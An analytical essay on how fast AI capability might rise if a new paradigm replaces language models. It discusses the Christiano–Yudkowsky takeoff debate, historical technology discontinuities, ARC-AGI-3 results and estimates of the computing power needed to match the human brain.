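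Tyre's mechanism seems to be real, although with reasoning models it took a couple of years rather than a few days. Reasoning didn't have to start from nothing, because the models had already read most published mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, only a little over two years after the release of o1. No reasoning model took over the world in its first week, however, which seems to support the gradual side.

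It's hard to know whether continual learning would be faster or slower than that. A system that learns from ordinary feedback doesn't need software to check its answers, so it could affect many more kinds of work. But ordinary feedback is also slow and vague. Patel has to watch an edited video before he can say what's wrong with it, and in that time a proof checker can reject a thousand bad proofs.

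By December 2026 companies were still freezing their main models before release, so nobody has yet run the real test.

### Waiting for the next transformer

In his May 2026 essay "New Paradigms Won't Save You", Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that needing a new paradigm changes surprisingly little. He makes one argument about when the paradigm will arrive and another about what happens after that.

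Alexander uses Lindy's Law to estimate when a new paradigm might arrive. It gives a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within about five. He points out that people who think language models are enough also expect AGI in about three to five years. Even someone who is sure that AI needs a new paradigm therefore can't rule out AGI by the early 2030s.

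He considers the objection that each new paradigm should be harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. He replies that fields also attract more researchers as they grow, and that the two effects roughly cancel out in practice. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so he thinks the next advance will probably come sooner than the formula suggests.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance you choose. Alexander's own list of landmarks has several more, and the same formula gives very different results for them:

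| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

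Alexander stops at deep learning because he thinks AGI will very likely use a neural network, since the human brain is one, and because deep learning seems a sensible way to copy the brain's learning on a computer. This is a fair reply to LeCun, who may well agree, but it will be less convincing to the many AAAI respondents who thought human-level reasoning needs a large symbolic component. If the missing ability needs only a modest addition, such as better memory, the shorter waits in the first two rows may be more realistic.

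The calculation also assumes that one advance is enough. Suppose AI needs two advances as big as the transformer, that researchers can't start on the second until they have the first, and that each wait follows the same formula. The chance of getting both within three years is about 4%, rising to 25% after about 12 years and 50% after about 28. If researchers could look for both at once, the chance within three years would be about 6%. LeCun lists at least four missing abilities, though he thinks a good world model would provide several of them together, so the odds depend heavily on whether those abilities require one discovery or four.

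None of this says how fast takeoff would be.

### From wherever it left off

Alexander's second argument does concern the speed of the transition. He thinks companies won't risk switching to a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try out proposals that researchers already have. He expects one of these to work, and scaling to then continue from the point where language models got stuck, at about the same rate as before. So he thinks the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from language models, even if they never reach AGI themselves.

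He's probably right about the starting point, at least for the large companies. They have little reason to switch to a method much worse than what they already sell, and they will notice if one becomes much better. So when they switch, the new systems will probably be about as capable as the old ones.

It's much less clear why progress should then continue at the old rate. A new method that catches up with language models must have been improving faster than they were, and it would be an odd coincidence if it slowed to their pace just as it caught up. Alexander himself notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says most of that time went into scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to do again. If he's right, a new method could make in a year or two the progress that took language models much longer, which makes a return to the old rate even harder to explain.

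The old pace makes sense in one case, where developers add the missing part to a full-sized language model. The new system would not have to catch up with existing models. Later improvements might then depend on bigger computers, as they did before, and computers would keep growing at the old rate. Alexander's forecast therefore fits an added component such as continual learning much better than it fits a replacement like the one Byrnes expects.

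The few months of confusion also depend on somebody already having the right idea. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone did the same thing and the field now has more companies than ideas. If he's right, a stall could last for years. Companies would probably keep building data centres for at least part of that time, so whatever finally worked would have much more computing power available than language models had when they stalled.

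## Whether a partly working version is useful

AI could transform the world years after someone finds what language models lack, or only weeks after. The delay depends on what a system can do while the new part is half built or other parts are still missing.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an AI needs five parts, each scored from 0 to 1 on how well it works. Four parts score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.1. If the AI's ability is the average of the scores, raising the fifth part to 0.9 takes it from 0.74 to 0.90, a gain of about 22%. But if each part is useless without the others, it makes more sense to multiply the scores. The same improvement then raises ability from 0.066 to 0.59, a ninefold increase.

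The size of that jump doesn't depend on the number of parts. If nineteen of twenty parts were at 0.9, raising the last from 0.1 to 0.9 would still multiply the product by nine. But the jump does require the other parts to be ready first. If all five parts instead rise together from 0.5 to 0.9, in equal steps over ten years, the product also ends at 0.59, but it grows by only about 26% in the last year.

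For the transition to be sudden, the late part also has to improve quickly. If that part takes ten years to go from 0.1 to 0.9, the ninefold increase also takes ten years.

Whether an incomplete machine is useful depends on what it lacks. A car with a weak engine still drives slowly, but a car without a steering wheel is useless. Most of the argument about takeoff speed is about which of these an incomplete AI would resemble.

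### Christiano's cruder versions

Paul Christiano expects early versions to be weak but useful. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Developers want something useful at every stage. If generality is very valuable, they will accept a slow or expensive system to get it early, so the first general AI should be weak. He thinks humans' sudden lead over chimpanzees is weak evidence about technology, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness.

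He also expects people to make up for what AI can't do. He thinks that by the time AI can do without the last person in a process, that person will be adding only modestly to the output. In the five-part example, a human helper might raise the missing part from 0.1 to 0.5. When the AI learned to do that part itself, its ability would be less than double what it was with the helper. People already use language models this way. Programmers keep track of information the model loses, and Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis.

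When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that powerful AI would have predecessors but denied that one with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the impact. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights needn't be 95% as intelligent as one with all 20. He asked which cryptocurrency before Bitcoin had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He said the first nuclear reactor did have a predecessor that could almost sustain a chain reaction, which was the same reactor an hour earlier.

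His examples show that a small technical difference can have a huge effect, but not how often it does, because he picked cases where it did. He said he had trouble thinking of a clear case where it didn't, but there are plenty. BlackBerry sold millions of smartphones before the iPhone existed, and many people used AltaVista to search the web before Google.

Christiano framed his own view in terms of how long an AI would take to improve itself into a superintelligence. In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky considered an AI that would need two years and one that would need two hours. Christiano guessed that the time needed halves about once a year. At that rate, the two-hour AI would arrive about thirteen years after the two-year AI, which would have become a superintelligence long before then. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but not that it would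 clearly come more than two years earlier. If the gap were shorter than that, the two-hour AI would become a superintelligence first.

That is close to the real disagreement, but neither of them had good evidence about the halving time. Christiano based his guess on the current rate of progress in hardware and software, which a new paradigm could change.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the value of an incomplete system depends on its surroundings. He said a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations has almost no economic value, but the same car would be very valuable if a country built new cities where only such cars could use the roads. He expected real governments not to allow much of this, so the final jump might look more sudden than the technical progress behind it.

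### What the Wright brothers' first flight stands for

In the same discussion, Christiano said that AI would develop like computers, cars, solar panels or nearly anything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily have used the Wright Flyer, the aeroplane the Wright brothers flew in 1903, as his example. Christiano answered that the Wright Flyer had to improve a lot before it mattered. He thought this was also why so few people had been working on flight.

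Yudkowsky wasn't impressed. When Christiano and colleagues returned to the example later, he summed up his view as "Previous stuff didn't fly." He said historians can always fit an invention into a long story about travel afterwards, but people at the time couldn't have used that story to predict the invention.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano were comparing the first flight with different events. Yudkowsky compares it with the arrival of AGI, which is still to come, while Christiano compares it with something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. In Christiano's view, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened and wasn't immediately a huge deal, and companies are now improving the technology.

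Someone who thinks AI needs a new paradigm can't simply adopt Christiano's version, because the new paradigm may not have produced a working system yet. But they can still expect its first working system to be unimpressive, as the first aeroplane was. The Wright brothers' first flight covered about 37 metres, too short a distance to compete with the railways.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to using other inventions to predict how weak the first AGI would be. He said its weakness depends on how general intelligence works, and you can't learn that from the history of steamships. When Christiano, Ngo and colleagues continued the argument, he compared such predictions to worrying that a bookshop won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. He said we already have one example of general intelligence, humans, and that humans took over the world.

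Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the comparison. He argued that if new discoveries in dozens of unrelated fields rarely have a big immediate impact, there may be a common reason that nobody has identified. He would start with a probability of around 5% that a discovery would have such an impact, and raise it only for a specific reason. He thought the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons was such a reason. He saw no equivalent for AI, since he didn't think brains were fundamentally different from artificial neural networks.

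Shah's approach seems sensible, and its answer depends heavily on what kind of ingredient is missing. Better memory for a language model would hardly be comparable to new physics. A learning algorithm that picks up any job from a few examples might be, and then 5% would be too low.

### Where investment is thin

Another reason Christiano expects gradual progress is that important technologies attract money. Once thousands of people are working on something, they have usually made the easy improvements, and nobody gets far ahead with one clever idea.

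Christiano's own figures on the board game Go show what can happen without that crowd. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating system for players. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at the earlier rate but took about five. After adjusting for better hardware and generous ratings, Christiano still thought AlphaZero was probably about ten years ahead of the trend. He said this was because very little money had gone into Go before DeepMind arrived.

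Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. He thinks the most important inventions often come from neglected parts of big fields. Billions of dollars were going into better software at the time, but no other team of that size with access to a large company's computers was building anything like AlphaGo.

For a new paradigm, Yudkowsky's point seems at least as strong as Christiano's. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on language models and their data centres, so a surprise worth ten years of progress is unlikely there, but the alternatives get far less money. Christiano allowed for a new competitor that improves faster than the established method, but he bet that people would notice and fund it while it was still slightly worse, so it would not arrive as a sudden large advance. That bet looks better than it did in 2021, because LeCun and Silver have each raised over a billion dollars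 before having a product.

### How often technologies jump

Researcher Carl Shulman said that a sudden leap in AI algorithms would be a "separate, additional miracle". He already expected progress to speed up greatly once AI systems improved each other, and thought a rare breakthrough was unlikely to happen at the same time. He based this partly on a large historical study.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts kept extending until 2020, covers 38 technological trends, from the size of ships to the brightness of artificial light. The researchers calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance came. If something had been improving by two units a year, and an invention took it from 600 units to 800 five years after the last measurement, that would be 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

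They called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of progress and large if it was worth at least a hundred. Twenty of the 38 trends had a substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. But many of these jumps were in trends too irregular to extrapolate with much confidence. Only ten events caused a large jump that was also a clear break with the past. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are more like an upper limit than an average.

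Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of the largest ship. They occurred in none of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job. Six is a small sample, but the result fits Cotra's explanation of Christiano's view. She said he expects smooth progress in things many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in things hardly anyone was trying to improve, such as the height of a flight. Nuclear weapons fit the same pattern. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in how much destruction a given amount of money could buy.

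The study's figures for aeroplanes give some support to both sides. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 had only one jump of more than ten years' progress, in 1956, so the Wright Flyer began a fairly smooth trend, as Christiano would expect. But in 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and the speed at which people could cross the ocean jumped by more than a century of progress. Aeroplanes had improved steadily for sixteen years before they could cross the ocean, which only ships had done until then.

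Even then, passengers had to wait another twenty years for a regular aeroplane service across the North Atlantic. A new AI paradigm could similarly improve smoothly by its own standards and then abruptly overtake language models in one field after another. But software spreads much faster than airliners, so the twenty-year wait is probably not a good guide.

The study has some serious limits as evidence about AI:

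- A ten-year threshold is very high for a field that moves this fast. If an algorithm brought five years of AI progress in a week, it would change the world without counting as a jump.
- The results depend on how you draw the trend. The Great Eastern, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of one that was itself accelerating.
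- AI Impacts found no ten-year jump from AlexNet, but it had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

It also found cases where an invention changed the speed of later progress. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. Around the time a new class of superconductors appeared in 1987, it began rising by 5.7 degrees a year, fourteen times as fast. This is evidence against Scott Alexander's forecast that progress would continue at the old rate under a new paradigm.

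### Whether transformers were a jump

The transformer is probably the best test within AI, since so many people describe the missing ingredient as another advance of that size. Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether transformers would make the graphs of AI progress jump. Christiano didn't think so, because they had helped significantly but not by a huge amount compared with making models bigger. He admitted that he had only one good graph in mind.

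Two papers on how performance changes with scale mostly support him. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) studied recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time and which researchers used for language before transformers. These networks already improved smoothly and predictably with more data. Better designs reduced errors, but they didn't seem to change how fast errors fell as the data grew.

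In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared transformers with LSTMs, the most popular recurrent networks. Both predicted words near the beginning of a passage about equally well. After roughly a hundred words, LSTMs benefited little from additional preceding text, while transformers kept improving. The gap was widest for large models and long passages.

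The transformer was a modest improvement at first, and its lead grew as companies scaled it up. It also had a useful predecessor. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, lets a network look back at whichever earlier words matter most. Researchers had added it to recurrent networks about three years earlier, and Google was using the combination in its translation service before the transformer existed. This history is almost exactly what Christiano would predict.

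Yudkowsky had already said it wouldn't contradict his view much if the decisive technology made little difference to existing tasks at first and then improved much faster on tasks that few people cared about yet. That also describes the transformer fairly well. "Attention Is All You Need" presented it mainly as a better translation system, and hardly anyone in 2017 was testing whether translation systems could write software. A model can gain a new skill without a visible jump in the graph of its word-prediction errors.

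If the missing ingredient is an advance like the transformer, there would probably be a period of visible improvement, as there was in the five years between the first transformer and ChatGPT. The period would probably be shorter this time because the computers already exist.

### Reasoning models and ARC-AGI-3

Reasoning models also had a useful early version. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski points out that before reasoning models were trained, people already got better answers by asking language models to think step by step. Training then made the models much better at this.

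Demski describes each stage of language-model training as removing a limit. A model that only copies human text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. Training with human feedback raises the limit to whatever people can recognise as good, even if they couldn't have produced it. In subjects where software can check the answers, the model can go further still. Each stage was useful before the next one existed, so this history fits the average in the five-part example better than the product.

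ARC-AGI-3, a test that François Chollet's ARC Prize launched in March 2026, suggests the opposite. It puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without giving it the rules or the goal, so the AI has to explore, work out what to do, remember what it learned and plan. An AI that explores well but forgets what it found will still fail, which makes the test a good example of abilities that multiply.

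| When | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure is from the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), which also reported that people could solve every environment. The September score on the standard setup is from ARC Prize's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3". The score with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to the test, is from Constantin's "Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model" (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both of ARC Prize's November figures in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

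The best published score rose from almost zero to most of the way to 100% in six months, and OpenAI didn't declare a new paradigm. That should worry anyone who assumes language models will improve steadily. It should also make people more careful about treating a sudden rise as proof that somebody has found what AI was missing.

In September, changing the software around the same model raised its score by 37 percentage points. The standard harness already lets a model keep notes while it works. So some of the model's apparent lack of intelligence came from how it was connected to its task, which engineers can change much faster than they can invent a new way of learning.

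OpenAI wasn't the only one to improve. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a group called Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Its system can run offline, and anyone can use the code. If a new paradigm's first success spread this quickly, a sudden advance wouldn't necessarily leave one company far ahead.

For nearly a decade, Gary Marcus has wanted AI to build symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says Astra does this, and calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating". ARC Prize had published an example in which Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were in an environment and what each control did. Marcus adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works, so it may contain a more important change than the company has announced. If it doesn't, an ordinary successor to today's models has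 at least part of one of the best-known abilities that AI was thought to be missing.

He also says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, which seems likely. The best score on the standard setup rose more than sixtyfold between March and September, but AI didn't become sixty times as useful at work. When a test requires several abilities at once and everyone starts near zero, progress will look abrupt even if each ability has been improving steadily for years. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that AI can pass a threshold quickly, but much weaker evidence that passing it transforms anything else.

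### Many missing ideas and one sudden arrival

The view of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski's opponent in the debate about timelines, is a good check on LeCun's reasoning. Benson-Tilsen also thinks a great deal is missing. In his view, a very strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas", which evolution found through an enormous search. He thinks people have few of these ideas so far, and that those few aren't very impressive.

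He uses this to argue that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years. That follows reasonably well, because finding many ideas should take longer than finding one. But it doesn't follow that AI would improve gradually along the way. Suppose three of the five parts in the invented example are missing, with scores of 0.1, and researchers fix them one at a time:

| Missing parts fixed | Average | Product |
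|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.0008 |
| One | 0.58 | 0.007 |
| Two | 0.74 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.59 |

If the parts are useful separately, each discovery makes a visible difference, and LeCun is right to expect steady progress. If the parts only work together, each discovery still multiplies ability by nine, but the system can hardly do anything after the first two. Researchers might spend twenty years on those two and get most of the practical benefit only with the third. In that case, if more ideas were missing, the transition would take longer to arrive but would be just as sudden.

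Benson-Tilsen also offers some evidence that the other parts are ready. He says a person who could do everything language models can do would be far better than the models at new problems, and Demski agrees. If so, a missing idea that let the models use what they know could have a large effect straight away. Eli Tyre argues something similar about continual learning, though Benson-Tilsen expects a much longer wait for the missing idea.

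But in an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen says that AI could transform the world without being AGI. He defines AGI as something that affects the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to make powerful things. So someone who thinks almost all the important ideas are missing can still expect an incomplete system to matter a great deal.

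People could get evidence on this well before anyone builds AGI. Companies working on a new paradigm will presumably test memory, prediction and planning separately, as well as the whole system. If each better part soon makes the whole system better at work that customers pay for, Christiano's cruder versions are arriving and the transition will probably be gradual. If the parts keep improving for years while the whole system remains useless, a jump becomes more likely, although a dead end would look much the same from outside. Engineers could more easily tell a coming jump from a dead end if they had a small system that already worked and weakened one part at a time. If the system gets a little worse each time, the parts are useful separately. If it fails completely whichever part they weaken, investors shouldn't be quick to give up on a larger version that still has one part missing.

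## How much computing power it needs and who can build it

The speed of the transition also depends on how much computing power the new method needs, and estimates of that differ enormously. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that matching the human brain would take about 100,000 to a million graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI. Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a single GPU from a gaming PC could run human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch.

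Suppose a company owns 100,000 GPUs on the day the new method reaches human level. If LeCun's lower figure is right, the company can run one human-level AI at human speed. To run a second, it has to build another data centre, so the number of AIs can grow only as fast as people build chip factories and power stations. If Byrnes is right, the company can run 100,000 human-level AIs that day and put them all to work on improving AI.

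LeCun's and Byrnes's estimates differ by five or six powers of ten, which is easily enough to turn a gradual takeoff into a sudden one, but they weren't estimating quite the same thing.

### What the two figures measure

Asked whether human-level AI would need new hardware, LeCun said it would if people wanted it everywhere, because a GPU uses between half a kilowatt and a kilowatt, while the brain uses about 25 watts. By his figures, matching one brain would take between 50 megawatts and a gigawatt, or 2 million to 40 million times the brain's power. He thought computers might match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades. He didn't explain how he estimated the number of GPUs needed, and he was talking about running a system, not training it.

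Byrnes's guess covers training too. Training on a single gaming GPU might take many months, so he expects researchers to use at least ten or so of Nvidia's H100s for a couple of weeks. He also says the new paradigm would need less than a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. These figures are at least consistent with each other. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, would need a little over three weeks to do that many.

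He gives his reasons in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which considers the narrower case of an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, about three years after people widely know how to build one. He gives a 75% chance that one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU that was new at the time, could run it at human speed. This forecast is about a mature system that many people have worked to make efficient, so it could be right even if the first version needs a thousand times as much computing power.

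### Counting the brain's operations

Most estimates of the required computing power start with how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to do what the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating this number.

Carlsmith put the most weight on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the computation needed for learning would probably fall within the same range, although he was less sure of that.

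Another way to estimate the brain's computing power starts with a task that both brains and computers can do, such as recognising pictures. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, so matching the human rate of about ten pictures a second would take 10¹⁰ operations a second. Carlsmith supposed that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as many, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, though he called some of these inputs "very made-up".

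His remaining methods use physical limits and communication. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. Matching the brain's abilities could require more than that, because the brain may not work like a conventional computer. For communication, Carlsmith cited a rough estimate by Paul Christiano that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a GPU that cost about $10,000 in 2020. That would suggest 10¹⁴ operations a second or fewer.

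Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He was estimating a sufficient amount, not the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that a bridge can be built with that many bricks but not whether half as many would be enough. He also stressed that having a powerful enough computer doesn't mean having the right software.

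At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, LeCun's 100,000 to a million GPUs could do 10²⁰ to 10²¹, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range. LeCun may have been thinking of memory or connections as well as arithmetic, but he didn't say. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was in between, at 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration.

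Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers the estimate, preferring 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ and thinking one operation per signal is enough. He is then comfortable dividing by perhaps another hundred, because programmers can write the brain's algorithm directly for a computer without simulating neurons. He admits he doesn't justify the factor of a hundred, but the general idea is sensible, since simulating a machine exactly can take far more computing power than reproducing its useful behavior. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. An exact software copy of it ran poorly on a PC a thousand times as fast, while copies good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

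He therefore considers 10¹⁴ operations a second a very cautious upper limit. Yudkowsky goes much further, saying he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a 1995 home computer, though it might take them centuries to work out how.

Byrnes's case is weaker on memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needed one byte, the system would take up 100 terabytes, but an RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes. He replies that synapses do calculations as well as storing information, so the brain needs far more of them than it would for storage alone. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books, he raised that limit to 100 gigabytes. That wouldn't fit on the card, but he stood by his original forecast.

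One reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a gaming GPU reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second only when it multiplies large, dense grids of numbers, whereas the brain's signals are sparse. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought training would need about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. If he's right, someone working at home couldn't afford the system, but a startup with tens of millions of dollars easily could.

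### What a lifetime of learning costs

To estimate the cost of training, people multiply the brain's operations per second by the length of a childhood. A reader who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* used about 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime, and said that this much computing cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. A GPU doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 83,000 hours, so the 2025 price works out to about $2.40 an hour if the chip always runs at full speed.

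The table applies the same prices to 20 years of learning, or about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, using different estimates of the brain's speed. LeCun's figures are converted from his number of GPUs, and he didn't offer them as training estimates.

| Operations per second | Basis | Operations in 20 years | Cost in 2025 | Cost in about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith's main range, low end | 6 × 10²¹ | $4,000 | $600 |
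| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's cautious upper limit | 6 × 10²² | $40,000 | $6,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough | 6 × 10²³ | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith's main range, high end | 6 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $6 million |
| 10²⁰ | LeCun, 100,000 GPUs | 6 × 10²⁸ | $40 billion | $6 billion |
| 10²¹ | LeCun, a million GPUs | 6 × 10²⁹ | $400 billion | $60 billion |

A university group could afford many failed attempts before it succeeded if any of the first three estimates is right. At LeCun's upper figure, one attempt in 2025 would have cost more than the four big technology firms spend on AI infrastructure in a year.

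But this method assumes that somebody already has a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Another reader asked why the right comparison was one lifetime rather than the whole of evolution, which had far more data and produced the brain's design. The lifetime figure could be much too low if researchers have to find that design by brute-force search, but evolution's search matters much less if they can work the design out from theory and small experiments. The reader who gave the $200,000 estimate thought both were possible, and that cheap computing alone shouldn't raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

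The ratio between training and use matters even more. Raising a person to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of adult work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated that estimate from language models.

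Multiplying a year of work at Byrnes's 10¹⁴ operations a second by 300 million gives about 10³⁰ operations for training, nearly 50,000 times as many as for GPT-4. People can therefore agree on how much computing a finished mind needs and still disagree by a factor of ten million about how much it takes to train one. Byrnes thinks the new paradigm will be like the brain in this respect, but says he has no great explanation for why language models are so different.

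### What small models show

In 2025, two very small models did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, the first of François Chollet's tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

In June, Guan Wang and colleagues at the startup Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million adjustable numbers. They reported a score of 40% on ARC Prize's puzzles, and ARC Prize measured 32% on puzzles it keeps private. In October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, reported 45% for her Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million adjustable numbers. DeepSeek's R1 language model, which has 671 billion, had scored about 16%.

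Jolicoeur-Martineau's model was nearly 100,000 times smaller than R1, and LeCun's lower figure and Byrnes's differ by about the same factor. Changing the method can save a huge amount of computing on some tasks.

ARC Prize then tested which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mattered. A standard transformer of the same size did nearly as well, so the brain-inspired design contributed little. Much of the gain came from a loop in which the model repeatedly revised its answer, and from training on many altered copies of each puzzle. The model also trained on worked examples from the puzzles it was tested on. When the researchers trained it on those examples alone, its score on the public puzzles fell only from 41% to 31%, which means most of its skill came from practice on those particular puzzles.

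This is almost the opposite of the general learner Byrnes expects. Neither small model can read a manual or run a business, and both scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the test. Large language models have since done far better on both versions.

Small programs have long beaten people at narrow tasks. In 2018 Christiano pointed out that playing chess much better than a person takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked this and found that a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. A machine designed for science might also need much less computing power than a human brain, which evolution didn't design for science. Christiano thought that was conceivable, but he thought science makes better use of the brain than chess does.

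V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is more relevant to LeCun's plans because it is a world model built on his JEPA design. The largest version has about 1.2 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than a leading language model. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict what happens when a robot arm moves. It could then plan simple tasks, such as picking up and moving an object, in laboratories that did not appear in its training data.

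It is impressive that V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot video, but it had first trained on a million hours of other video. By LeCun's own count, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 had watched over 60 times as much, and four-year-olds are still far better at handling objects. If V-JEPA 2 is typical of how efficiently the next paradigm learns, training a human-level version will take much more than a few GPUs.

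LeCun told Fridman that doctoral students could still do innovative work on world models and planning without huge computers, although large datasets might be necessary. So even if he is right that a finished system needs a vast data centre, a small group could discover how to build it.

### The computers already exist

Like Scott Alexander, Byrnes thinks companies wouldn't have to repeat the years they spent scaling up language models. They already have huge data centres and a large pool of experts in running AI on many chips at once.

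This computing overhang weakens the link between high computing requirements and a slow takeoff. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 GPUs at a single site in Memphis in 2024, the year LeCun gave his estimate, so his lower figure is already within reach. Nobody could have used a method that needs 100,000 GPUs in 2015, and its progress would have depended on how fast data centres were built. In 2026, a big company could try it as soon as it had moved other work off its chips. If LeCun is right, though, adding more systems after the first would still take time, because each copy would need as many chips again.

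If Byrnes is right about computing needs, there would be almost no such brake. He thinks that when AGI arrives, the world may already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. This also affects an argument for developing AI quickly. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that getting AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a computing overhang. Byrnes replies that if one gaming GPU is enough for a human-level system, the overhang has been enormous for years, and hurrying won't prevent it. Given his premise, he seems right. If each system needs 10,000 GPUs, Altman's argument is stronger, because the number of systems people could run at once would still depend heavily on how many chips companies had built.

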